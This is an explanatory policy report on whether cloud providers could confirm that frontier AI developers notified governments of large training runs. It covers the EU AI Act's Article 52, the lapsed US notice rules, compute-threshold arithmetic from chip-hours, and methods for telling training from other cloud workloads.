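# Using cloud providers to confirm that AI training runs were notified to governments

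## What is a training-run notification, and why ask a cloud provider about it?

A training-run notification is a notice from an AI developer to a government body that the developer is training, or is about to train, a model above a set size. Training is the stage at which a model learns from a large body of data. For the biggest models, it uses tens of thousands of specialised chips for months and can happen without anyone outside the company knowing. Requiring notification gives the government some warning. The body that receives the notice, called the receiving authority, usually belongs to the developer's home country or to the market it serves. Under the EU's AI Act, the receiving authority is the European Commission.

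Size here means training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10^21 FLOP and GPT-4 at 2 × 10^25, ten thousand times as much. A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The best-known threshold is 10^26 FLOP, from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025.

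Regulators can apply a threshold based on operation count before training starts, because developers already know roughly how much compute they plan to use, whereas they often discover a model's abilities only after training, and sometimes only after release. A high threshold also exempts almost everybody. In 2024, Belfield estimated that only a few companies could carry out runs of this kind, and only once or twice a year. An operation count is still a crude measure, and he concedes that regulating by what a model can do would be more direct.

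### What a notice might contain

Training-run notifications have no standard form. In *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, Belfield (2025) gives a useful list of what companies could share before a run, though no statute requires all of it. The paper is about the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments that sixteen companies made at the Seoul summit in 2024.

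He expects companies to regard five of the items as commercially sensitive:

- the expected start and end dates of training, which hint at a release date
- the expected compute, which hints at cost
- a description of the training data
- the expected capability of the model, including whether it will approach any risk threshold
- the location, ownership, energy source and total capacity of the computing cluster

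The list also includes security arrangements, but the main worry there is that a public description would help attackers. The same worry applies to the company's plan for monitoring the model's progress and risks during training. Belfield thinks companies are unlikely to mind disclosing which internal teams and outside bodies will evaluate the model, since they publish that information after training anyway.

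Most of this sensitivity concerns publication. Belfield treats home governments as trusted recipients that can be given details the public cannot. He adds that giving commercial secrets to a government should not raise competition-law concerns, unlike passing them privately to a select group of competitors. That caveat matters with cloud providers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out chips and also build AI models or hold stakes in companies that do. A developer may be willing to describe its dataset to its own government but not to its cloud provider.

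### The notice that never arrives

An authority can count the notices it receives, but it has no list of the training runs that should have been reported. If no notice arrives this month, the authority can't tell whether nobody is training a large model or somebody is and hasn't reported it.

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) faced a version of this problem in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, which proposes that developers register large models confidentially with a national office. They expected most if not all compliance to come from people who mean no harm, and they saw this as a benefit because anyone who avoided registering would stand out as deserving a closer look. But this works only if somebody has another way of noticing the people who don't register.

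Not everyone thinks the gap is serious. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, calls unsanctioned training above the threshold "perhaps the least concerning" of the obvious ways to evade oversight. It argues that only a few data centres can handle such training, and that those already had to report their location. That reporting duty came from the executive order that Trump later revoked, so the second point no longer applies. The scarcity of suitable sites still helps, but a government can know where a data centre is without knowing which of its tenants is training what.

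### What the landlord knows

A cloud provider rents out computing hardware over a network and knows who its customers are. U.S. rules call this service infrastructure as a service (IaaS), because the customer gets the machines and decides what to run on them. According to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most AI development as of early 2024 took place on rented chips, and a few large providers, mainly Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, held most of the data centres outside China that could train large models. Some leading developers already ran their own data centres at that time.

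A developer may buy cloud services through a reseller, which Lawfare describes as an intermediary that bundles cloud providers' infrastructure and services and sells them to others. In that case, the provider's invoice may not name the company training the model.

Providers also know roughly how much computing each customer could have done, because they bill by the chip-hour and, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out, chip-hours convert into operations. The number of operations is the number of chips, times the peak speed of each, times the seconds in use, times the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Any provider would notice a rental large enough for a run of 10^26 operations, which *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) estimates needs around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90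 days at 34 percent of peak. (Taking the H100's peak as 10^15 operations a second gives a total nearer 1.6 × 10^26, so the estimate leaves some slack.)

Heim and colleagues set out four roles that a provider could play on the strength of this position:

- As a **securer**, it protects the building, the network and the customer's model against theft and sabotage.
- As a **record keeper**, it retains high-level information on who used how much hardware and when, much of which it already collects for billing. Investigators can turn to these records after an incident.
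- As a **verifier**, it actively checks something: who the customer is, whether the job looks like training, or whether the compute used matches the customer's account of it.
- As an **enforcer**, it restricts or cuts off access when a customer breaks the rules.

They compare this to what governments already ask of airlines, which maintain security plans, keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding. The comparison is fair on feasibility but less reassuring on privacy. They acknowledge this, warning that legal reporting requirements carry a risk of misuse or government overreach.

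### Confirming, reporting and checking accuracy

A provider could do any of these jobs without regularly reporting on its customers to a government. Heim and colleagues treat reporting separately, and think that in many cases providers should not disclose what they know unless a legal authority such as a warrant requires it. Discussions of cloud oversight often blur this distinction. They involve three different tasks, which give different information to different parties.

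Confirmation establishes, with a yes or no, whether a notification exists and covers the customer's use of the chips. The provider does not have to read the notification, and no government has to learn anything new about the customer.

Reporting means giving a government information about a customer or its training run. It is a routine disclosure when a provider does it regularly, whether or not anything is wrong. U.S. policy has leaned toward routine disclosure. The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, published in January 2024, would have required providers to report foreign customers' large training runs. KYC stands for "know your customer", a set of duties familiar from banking to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. Egan and Heim wanted more selective reporting, limited to customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government.

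Heim and colleagues also suggest a narrower kind of reporting, in which the provider contacts the government only when it has reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. Such exception reports fit well with confirmation, because something has to happen when a run turns out not to have been notified. If the provider refused to supply the chips but told nobody, the developer could try another provider, and the authority that receives notifications would never learn of the first attempt.

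Checking whether a notice is accurate is harder than either. A developer can file on time and in the proper form but describe a run half the size of the real one. *Certified Safe* identifies under-reporting of planned compute as the main way a firm would get an unsanctioned run past a regulator. A provider can catch some under-reporting if it knows what capacity the notice covers, because it can compare the notice with its own metering. It can't tell whether the developer described the training data honestly or gave a sincere estimate of the expected capability, so a notice it has confirmed can still be false.

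### Where the confirm-only idea comes from

The idea that a cloud provider should ask for proof of notification, and need not ask for more, developed over about nine months. In July 2023, Hadfield and colleagues wrote that once registration was compulsory, a developer's users, customers or service providers could ask it for evidence that it had registered. Their proposal has the essential feature of a confidential government filing that a private party checks only for existence, but it concerns models going into use and doesn't mention training runs or cloud companies specifically. In October, Egan and Heim suggested that if voluntary safety commitments became law, cloud providers could use their customer checks to ensure that developers complied before getting access to large amounts of compute, though they didn't include notification among their examples.

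Heim and colleagues combined the two ideas in March 2024. In discussing verification, they write that a provider could, before granting access, require a developer to "provide proof that they have appropriately notified the government" of a run above the threshold. They add, under enforcement, that regulation could oblige providers to require this proof. This appears to be the earliest explicit published statement of the idea, though company proposals and consultation responses from 2023 may contain an older one. Later that year, *AI Model Registries* (2024) returned to the registry version. It proposed enforcing registration mainly by requiring third parties to use only registered models, and secondarily by fining developers.

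Heim and colleagues give the idea only a sentence in each place, and do not say what would count as proof or who would issue it. They are writing about the American executive order, so the government being notified is the U.S. government. Elsewhere in the paper they consider foreign customers from allied countries, and propose that the provider might report to the customer's own government instead. That would avoid some diplomatic friction, but the provider would still be reporting on its customer. A confirm-only check for a foreign customer combines the proof from one passage with the home government from the other. The published literature contains no working scheme for such a check.

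### An illustration

Suppose a country allied with the United States requires developers to notify a national authority before any training run above 10^26 operations. A developer there plans a run of 1.6 × 10^26 operations and rents 60,000 H100 chips from a U.S. provider for 90 days from the start of March. The United States has no rule in force that requires the provider to report the job.

| Moment | What the provider knows | What the receiving authority knows | What the U.S. government knows |
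|---|---|---|---|
| January: the developer signs the contract | The customer's name and billing details, the number and type of chips, the rental dates | Nothing | Nothing |
| February: the developer files its notice | Nothing new | The contents of the notice, such as dates, compute, data and expected capability | Nothing |
| March to May: the run takes place | Chip-hours, power use and network traffic, enough for an estimate of compute | What the notice said | Nothing |
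| March to May, if the developer never filed | The same chip-hours, power use and network traffic | Nothing | Nothing |

In both of the last two rows, the provider sees a very large job but can't tell whether a notice was filed for it. The authority could spot a missing notice at once if it knew about the job, but it doesn't.

Suppose the provider asks the developer for a receipt before handing over the chips in March. The receipt is a signed token from the receiving authority showing that the developer filed a notification, and for what capacity and dates. The provider now knows that a notification was filed and can compare the capacity and dates with its own order records. It still knows nothing about the training data or the expected capability. The last column of the table does not change. If the developer has no receipt, the provider can hold back the chips and, depending on the rules,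 make an exception report.

The provider has to know that the customer falls under a notification law, which means knowing where the developer is based and what that country requires. This is harder when the developer buys through a reseller, because the provider's files then name the reseller, and a receipt made out to the developer won't match any customer in them.

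## Which governments now require notice of a training run?

As of December 2026, the European Union appears to be the only place that legally requires developers to notify a government of a very large training run before it ends. The United States had a similar requirement under President Biden, but President Trump ended it in January 2025. Federal measures since then have been voluntary, and the new state laws deal with other matters. A U.S. cloud provider that started confirming notifications now would therefore be confirming those required by the EU. Some of the customers involved would be American, because the EU requirement covers any developer that puts its model on the EU market.

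### How Article 52 works

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most advanced ones. It presumes a model is in this class once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the old American threshold. A customer could reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days with about 3,800 H100 chips running at 34 percent of peak speed, far fewer than the 60,000 chips in the earlier illustration.

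Article 52 of the Act, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 52* page as of July 2026, requires a developer to notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after its model meets the threshold, or after it becomes known that the model will. (The Act calls the developer a "provider", but this report uses "developer" to avoid confusion with cloud providers.)

The notice can be short. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), it should give the estimated compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and explain how the developer estimated it. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Developers file through EU SEND, a confidential document platform described in the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose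 AI models*.

Neither of those two items identifies the chips, the data centre or the dates of the run. The receipt in the earlier illustration depended on such details because it covered a stated capacity for stated dates. The Commission could certify that it had received a notice, but it would need to collect more information before a cloud provider could match that notice to a particular rental.

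A developer can argue in its notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk despite the compute used to train it. The developer has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Planned safety measures don't support the argument, because the Commission regards them as a way of managing the risk rather than proof that there is none. The developer has given notice whatever the Commission decides, so a cloud provider that checks only for a notice would find one.

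The duty to notify depends on where the developer will offer the model. A Californian company training in Texas must notify the European Commission if it intends to place the model on the EU market, and it must appoint a representative in the EU before releasing it there. A company training an even larger model only for customers elsewhere appears to have no such duty, because the AI Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the EU market. An unnotified run of 10^26 operations may therefore be legal. A cloud provider can't tell from its usage records whether a customer plans to release a model in the EU, so it would have to ask.

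### When does a developer know?

Notice can fall due before training ends because the two weeks may start when the developer knows that the model will cross the threshold. The Act's recitals, the explanatory text at the front, note that large runs take planning and that developers allocate the chips in advance. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate their compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is above 10^25, they should notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is below, they should keep tracking their compute during and after training, and notify the Commission if the total will exceed the threshold.

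The moment of knowing is still open to argument. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, tried to pin it down in an outside study for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service. They describe how a developer's certainty grows:

- Three to twelve months before training, the developer plans its infrastructure. It knows the most compute it could have, but little about how much it will use.
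- One to three months before, it designs the model and has a rough idea of the size and the amount of data.
- Two to six weeks before, it runs scaling experiments, which are small trial runs used to predict how the full-size model will behave.
- Between two weeks and a few days before, it fixes the configuration and commits the chips.
- From the first day of training it can measure actual use, and two to six months later it has the final total.

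The study recommends notification when the developer commits the chips. By then the estimate is reliable and most of the money is still unspent, though the regulator has little time to prepare. The study's dates are approximate. Its summary says in one place that the estimate becomes certain enough one to three weeks before training, and in another that the final decision on compute comes three to four weeks before. The study acknowledges that much of its guidance rests on limited data and informal conversations with employees of AI companies.

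Under these timings, a missing receipt is good evidence of a breach only about two weeks after training starts, for an ordinary run planned above the threshold from the outset. A developer that commits its chips five days before the start, and only then knows that it will cross the threshold, can lawfully file on the ninth day of the run. A cloud provider that demands a receipt at handover is therefore asking for it earlier than the law requires. If the provider demands it when the contract is signed, perhaps months before, the receipt may not exist yet. A provider could still set an earlier deadline in its contract.

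Notice rules are harder to apply to continuous training, in which a company keeps updating one model indefinitely and the compute builds up without a clear start or finish. Erben and colleagues suggest that notice should then be due when the developer commits to a training plan that will cross the threshold within a defined period. They also want developers to submit an early notice, then fuller ones once training is complete and once the model is final. The early notice would include the number and type of chips, their expected utilisation and the planned duration. A cloud provider could compare those details with a customer's order, which it couldn't do with a compute figure alone.

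### Which operations count

Besides the main training run, the Act's recitals include fine-tuning (further training on narrower material) and generating synthetic data (training data produced by another model) in "cumulative" compute. The European Commission's general rule is to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 private samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute used to generate all 100.

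Several large uses of chips don't have to be counted:

- testing the model, including attempts to make it misbehave
- exploratory research and failed experiments whose only product is what the staff learned
- training a separate reward model, which scores the main model's answers during training
- training the larger "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a bigger one
- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible

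Developers can estimate the total from the hardware, using essentially the chip-hours calculation described earlier, or from the model's design. For a standard dense language model, the design-based estimate is C ≈ 6 × P × D, where C is the total in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (the word fragments it trains on). One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which gives 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the threshold.

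The estimate only has to be accurate to within 30 percent. A developer that expects 0.9 × 10^25 could finish at nearly 1.2 × 10^25, so it has to keep monitoring.

The cloud bill therefore won't match the legal total. The provider charges for tests, failed experiments and reward models, none of which count, while computation the developer used to generate synthetic data on another company's chips may count. A customer billed for slightly more than 10^25 operations may have nothing to notify, but the provider could reasonably ask about a bill for ten times as much.

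### What happens to a model nobody notified

If the Commission learns of such a model, it can designate the model as having systemic risk. The developer's duties then run from the moment the model met the threshold, so failing to notify does not postpone them. The Commission can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's powers to demand information, evaluate models, order a recall and impose fines on developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

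Heavy fines may not come soon. The AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body for general-purpose AI models, expects to continue technical discussions and to use formal powers when those fall short, according to guidance summarised in CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

But the Commission first has to find out. A panel of scientific experts can alert it, and companies that build on a model can complain, but at least the second route works only once other companies have the model. Neither route lets the Commission observe a run in progress.

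Article 52 applies to whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market. A cloud company is covered only when it does those things itself. Erben and colleagues consider having cloud companies identify their large customers, but find it unclear whether the Act gives any authority to require this or to obtain the companies' data. They also estimate that about 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, so this would need foreign cooperation. As a gentler option, they suggest encouraging developers to request usage data from their cloud companies as proof of compliance. This would serve a similar purpose to a confirmation, but would reveal more.

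### The American duty that lapsed

Executive Order 14110 required companies to disclose more than the EU does. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies developing, or intending to develop, the most powerful models had to tell the federal government about current and planned training, how they protected it, who held the finished model and how it performed in safety tests. In addition to the 10^26 threshold, the order set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. A separate part of the order covered cloud companies and their foreign customers.

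In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed that developers meet their reporting duty through quarterly filings. Companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to begin within six months, then answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days.

This timetable would have worked better for a cloud check than Europe's. A company that planned its run six months ahead would have passed at least one filing date before training began, so its cloud provider could have expected a receipt on the first day. But the proposal covered only U.S. companies and people in the United States. If a foreign developer rented American chips from abroad, the provider would have had no filing to confirm unless the developer's own government required one.

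The proposed rule never took effect. The department had not finalized it when Trump revoked the underlying order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office (PPC Land).

### What the United States has now

Several newer American measures resemble notice of training but apply at a different point. Pre-release testing examines a finished or nearly finished model. Incident reports come after something goes wrong, and audits check whether a company has followed its own safety plan or the law. A developer could comply with all of these without telling any government about a training run while it was under way.

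Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, is about pre-release testing. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary framework in which developers can give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The framework covers models that pass a threshold on a classified test of cyber capabilities, regardless of compute, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models those are.

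The order lets a developer ask whether a model "under development" qualifies, which could reveal a training run before it ends. But asking is voluntary, and the order rules out any reading that would authorise mandatory licensing. The framework was still unpublished on 9 September, when ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to release it.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026, is also voluntary. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord therefore gives a cloud provider no government filing to check.

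State law is binding but has a different purpose. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report on the California, New York and Illinois laws, describes them as focused on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the older federal duty. It covers developers of models above a threshold of 10^26 operations, including those that have only started training one, but doesn't require them to announce the run. They must report critical incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Those summaries might reveal an unreleased model, but usually only once it already works.

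New York's RAISE Act requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to register with the state by 1 January 2027, when the law takes effect, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The registration covers the company, not individual training runs, so a cloud provider that confirmed it would not learn whether the developer had told anyone about a particular run. Once the law is in effect, these developers will have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect in 2027 and adds independent audits, which start in 2028 according to Tam's *United States*, a lawyer's guide to the new rules.

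Bills in Congress would make more of this compulsory. Tam lists proposals for audits, incident reports, testing before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, none of them enacted. Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require testing, published safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports to the Commerce Department. Neither summary mentions notice of training, so even Americans who want binding federal rules seem to be no longer seeking it.

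### China, the UK, Japan and South Korea

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, comes closest to the European duty. It applies safety duties to advanced models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP and requires companies to report to the science ministry on how they have met them. The reports cover risk management, and the Act doesn't tie them to the start of a training run.

China's main filing duty, under its 2023 measures on generative AI, requires a company to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the internet regulator before offering the public a service that could influence public opinion. The duty doesn't cover training a model that stays inside the company. The United Kingdom has no frontier AI statute, and its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers. Japan's AI Promotion Act of 2025 relies on guidance and cooperation and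 sets no fines.

### Is compute the right trigger?

A fixed number of operations is a poor measure of a model's danger, and it is getting worse. Erben and colleagues support compute thresholds but give many of the arguments against them. Compute only loosely predicts a model's average performance across many tasks and barely predicts its performance on a single task, which is a serious weakness when the concern is one skill, such as breaking into computer networks. Developers also get more from techniques applied after the main training run. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used roughly 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model in that later stage to improve the model's reasoning. Some newer models improve their answers by doing more computation when someone uses them, and training compute doesn't include that computation.

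The threshold also goes out of date quickly, and it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. Better methods achieve the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But the largest runs keep growing, and a regulator can examine only so many models, which is a reason to raise it. Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26, because 10^25 catches too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They also report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, compute rises tenfold in about a year and a half, so 10^26 would soon have the same problem. They propose reviewing the threshold twice a year.

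Defenders reply that the threshold is only a first filter. In the EU, it creates a presumption, which the developer can contest. The European Commission can also change the threshold, or designate a model below it if the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent. Compute is known in advance, and an outsider can check it without seeing the model. The Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for capability but considers it the most suitable basis for now.

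This reply is mostly right for a cloud check. A provider can convert chip-hours into operations, but it can't run a classified cyber test on a model that hasn't been trained yet. If governments move to triggers based on capability, as the June 2026 order does, cloud providers will have much less to confirm. The reply is weaker for small, efficient models. The Commission can designate such a model once it knows the model exists, but the developer owed no compute-based notice during training, so a cloud provider would have had no receipt to request. Distillation makes this more likely, because the compute used to train the parent model doesn't count toward the smaller model's total.

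### Notification duties compared

| Jurisdiction and status | Trigger | Who notifies | When | Whom | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 52: in force | More than 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute | Developer placing the model on the EU market | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing it will be met | European Commission | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
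| U.S., Executive Order 14110: revoked January 2025 | More than 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data) | Developer | On an ongoing basis, including planned runs | Federal government | Those of the Defense Production Act |
| U.S., Commerce proposal of September 2024: never final | Run above 10^26 operations, under way or planned within six months | U.S. developer | Every quarter | Bureau of Industry and Security | Those of the Defense Production Act |
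| U.S., Executive Order 14409: voluntary | Result on a classified cyber test | Developer, if it chooses | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | Federal agencies | None |
| California, New York, Illinois | No notice of training | – | – | – | – |
| South Korea: in force, but a report on safety measures | At least 10^26 FLOP, with further criteria | Company responsible for the model | Not tied to the start of training | Science ministry | Fine of up to 30 million won for ignoring a correction order |
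| China, UK, Japan | No notice of training | – | – | – | – |

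## What can a cloud provider see of a customer's training run?

Before a cloud provider can ask a customer for a receipt, it has to work out which customers might be doing a training run large enough to need one. Its business records provide most of the information it needs for this. They show how much computing a customer has bought and how the machines are connected, but little about what the customer is doing with them.

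### What the provider has on file

Heim and colleagues drew up an inventory of this data from privacy policies and from conversations with large and small providers.

| Data | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Yes, customers can fake much of it |
| Contract and billing | Number and type of chips, hours used | Yes | Hardly at all |
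| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy each chip and its memory are | Some providers collect it | Partly, probably at a cost in speed |
| The customer's work | Code, training data, model settings | Not normally | – |

Billing data is the most dependable information a provider has about a customer's training run. A customer can give a false name, but can't easily use a chip for an hour without the provider recording that hour. Customers don't usually share an AI chip, so the provider can usually attribute each hour of use to one customer.

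The provider learns a good deal before the chips are switched on. Heim and Egan (2023) wrote in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the Commerce Department, that customers who wanted more than 512 AI chips usually had to negotiate with the provider. Providers often designed custom clusters for the largest customers. The customer has to explain how it wants the chips networked, which shows the provider which machines could work on the same job, since they would need to be linked. Providers also meter the data entering and leaving a cluster, which can indicate whether machines elsewhere are taking part.

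The provider normally can't see the customer's code, training data or model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). Its staff don't look at customer data without permission, unless they need to do so to keep the cluster working or to comply with the law. Some providers also sell "confidential computing", which uses hardware features to prevent the provider from looking at all.

A provider therefore can't tell whether a customer is training on biological sequences, so it could not have applied the lower threshold that the revoked American order set for models trained on them. It also can't tell whether the customer started from scratch or brought in a model already trained elsewhere with 9 × 10^24 operations.

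Collecting more data would help, but customers have reason to object. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch and Fist, 2024) asks whether a French AI lab would want its American cloud company, often a direct competitor, to track what kinds of models it was developing. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that even measurements of how busy the chips are could reveal something about the customer's data. Billing records raise this problem less, because the provider needs them anyway.

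### Turning chip-hours into operations

Written as a formula, the conversion from chip-hours described earlier is:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips reach, is well below 100 percent because chips have to wait for data and for each other.

An Nvidia H100 can perform at most roughly 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. At 40 percent utilisation, it performs about 4 × 10^14 per second, or 1.4 × 10^18 per hour. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours, or 117 days on 25,000 chips. A run of 10^25 operations, the EU threshold, takes about 7 million chip-hours, or 12 days on the same cluster.

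Heim and Egan used the same assumptions to estimate that 48,000 H100s could perform 10^26 operations in 60 days. At $5 per chip-hour, a 2023 price, the run would cost about $350 million.

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours exactly, but it has to estimate utilisation, which heavily affects the total number of operations. A customer that used 70 million H100-hours would have done 7.5 × 10^25 operations at 30 percent utilisation, which is below the old American threshold, or 1.25 × 10^26 at 50 percent, which is above it.

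A customer's cloud bill puts a firm upper limit on how much computing the customer could have done. Chips can't run faster than their peak speed, so a customer billed for fewer than 28 million H100-hours can't have done 10^26 operations with 16-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast, the threshold is 14 million hours.

A provider can also measure the work more directly, using counters in the chips that record how many instructions they execute. Memory traffic gives a rougher indication, and power draw is less useful because it doesn't rise in proportion to the work done. Like the bill, these measurements cover everything the customer ran, not only the work that counts under EU rules.

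The H100 is also an ageing example. By January 2026 it brought in less than 10 percent of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). Nvidia expects 40,000 of its newer Rubin chips to deliver up to 1.4 × 10^21 training operations per second with 4-bit numbers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia touts benefits of its DSX MaxLPS site power management approach* (2026). That is up to 3.5 × 10^16 per chip, about 35 times the H100's 16-bit peak.

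| Chip and assumed utilisation | Chip-hours for 10^26 operations | Days on 25,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit, 30% | 94 million | 156 |
| H100, 16-bit, 40% | 70 million | 117 |
| H100, 16-bit, 50% | 56 million | 94 |
| Rubin, 4-bit, 20% | 4 million | 7 |
| Rubin, 4-bit, 40% | 2 million | 3 |

The Rubin rows are optimistic. Tom's Hardware believes that Nvidia estimated its figure rather than measuring it, and expects real workloads to achieve significantly less. Part of the gain comes from using shorter numbers, which are quicker to process but less precise. A developer that needs 16-bit numbers would get far fewer operations from the same chip. The provider would therefore need a separate chip-hour figure for each combination of chip and number length, but the bill doesn't include the length the customer used.

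### Rented capacity and cumulative compute

A rule can limit how much computing power a customer has at any one time, or how much computing it does in total. The American export rule of November 2026, which restricts remote access to chips by Chinese and some other foreign companies, limits computing power at any one time. The limit is 12 million "aggregate total processing performance" (TPP), according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

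A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. If the chip can handle several lengths, the highest result counts. An H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes one of the main U.S. controls on chip exports, which starts at a TPP of 4,800.

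Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPP of all the chips a customer can use, whether in one data centre or several linked ones. The limit of 12 million is equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of 750 from TechCrunch.

At 40 percent utilisation, 760 H100s need about 13 months to reach 10^25 operations and more than ten years to reach 10^26. A company could exceed the capacity limit for years without training anything large enough to require notification. A customer that rents 25,000 H100s for a single day has 33 times the capacity limit, but can do only about 8.5 × 10^23 operations, less than a tenth of the EU threshold. Conversely, a customer that stays just under 12 million TPP and keeps training the same model will eventually pass 10^25 operations.

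A provider can check a customer's computing capacity against the current order, but tracking cumulative compute requires it to keep a running total over months and, ideally, to know which hours went into which model.

Another difference is that TPP adjusts for the length of the numbers in bits, while a FLOP threshold counts every operation the same. At Nvidia's figure for 4-bit training, 12 million TPP is about 86 Rubin chips, which could do 10^25 operations in just over three months instead of 13 months.

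### Telling training from other work

Welch and Fist point out that a customer with 20,000 linked H100s is probably not hosting an ordinary website. But it could be running a popular chatbot rather than training a model. This is inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests. A busy service may use more computing in total than a training run.

Heim and Egan list several signs that distinguish training a model from serving it to users. Training keeps thousands of chips in constant contact, while a company can serve its users from many small groups of chips in different places. Chips in a training run tend to do the same operations at the same moment and then exchange results. A chatbot sends a steady stream of data to many internet addresses, with less traffic at night.

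The difference shows up in electricity use as well. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* cites earlier work on cloud data centres in which training left only about 3 percent of the power supply to spare, because all the chips peaked together. Inference left about 21 percent. (*Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) is itself a study of how to plan a data centre's power supply.)

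Some of these signs are becoming less useful. Shilov (2026) reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* that the biggest clusters are outgrowing single data centres, so heavy traffic between sites no longer rules out training. Heim and Egan had expected a training run's traffic to stay inside one cluster.

Amazon Web Services and other providers already do similar detection to find customers who mine cryptocurrency in breach of their terms. For AI training, researchers have built classifiers, programs that sort jobs into categories. Heim and colleagues cite one that reached 95 percent accuracy at distinguishing AI jobs across ten model designs. They doubt that it would do as well in a real cloud, because researchers mostly generated the test data themselves on a small range of hardware.

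*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports better results, though still under test conditions. The study used nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once per second during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Its classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1 percent of the training and mistook about 3 percent of the other work for training. The largest test used eight chips, whereas a frontier run uses tens of thousands.

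In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) measured the power going into a single H200 chip with an external probe. From 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI tasks, he could distinguish training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy. An external probe is most useful to an inspector who doesn't trust the owner of the machines, since the owner could falsify the chip's own readings. A cloud provider checking a tenant needs one less, as long as it controls the software that collects the readings.

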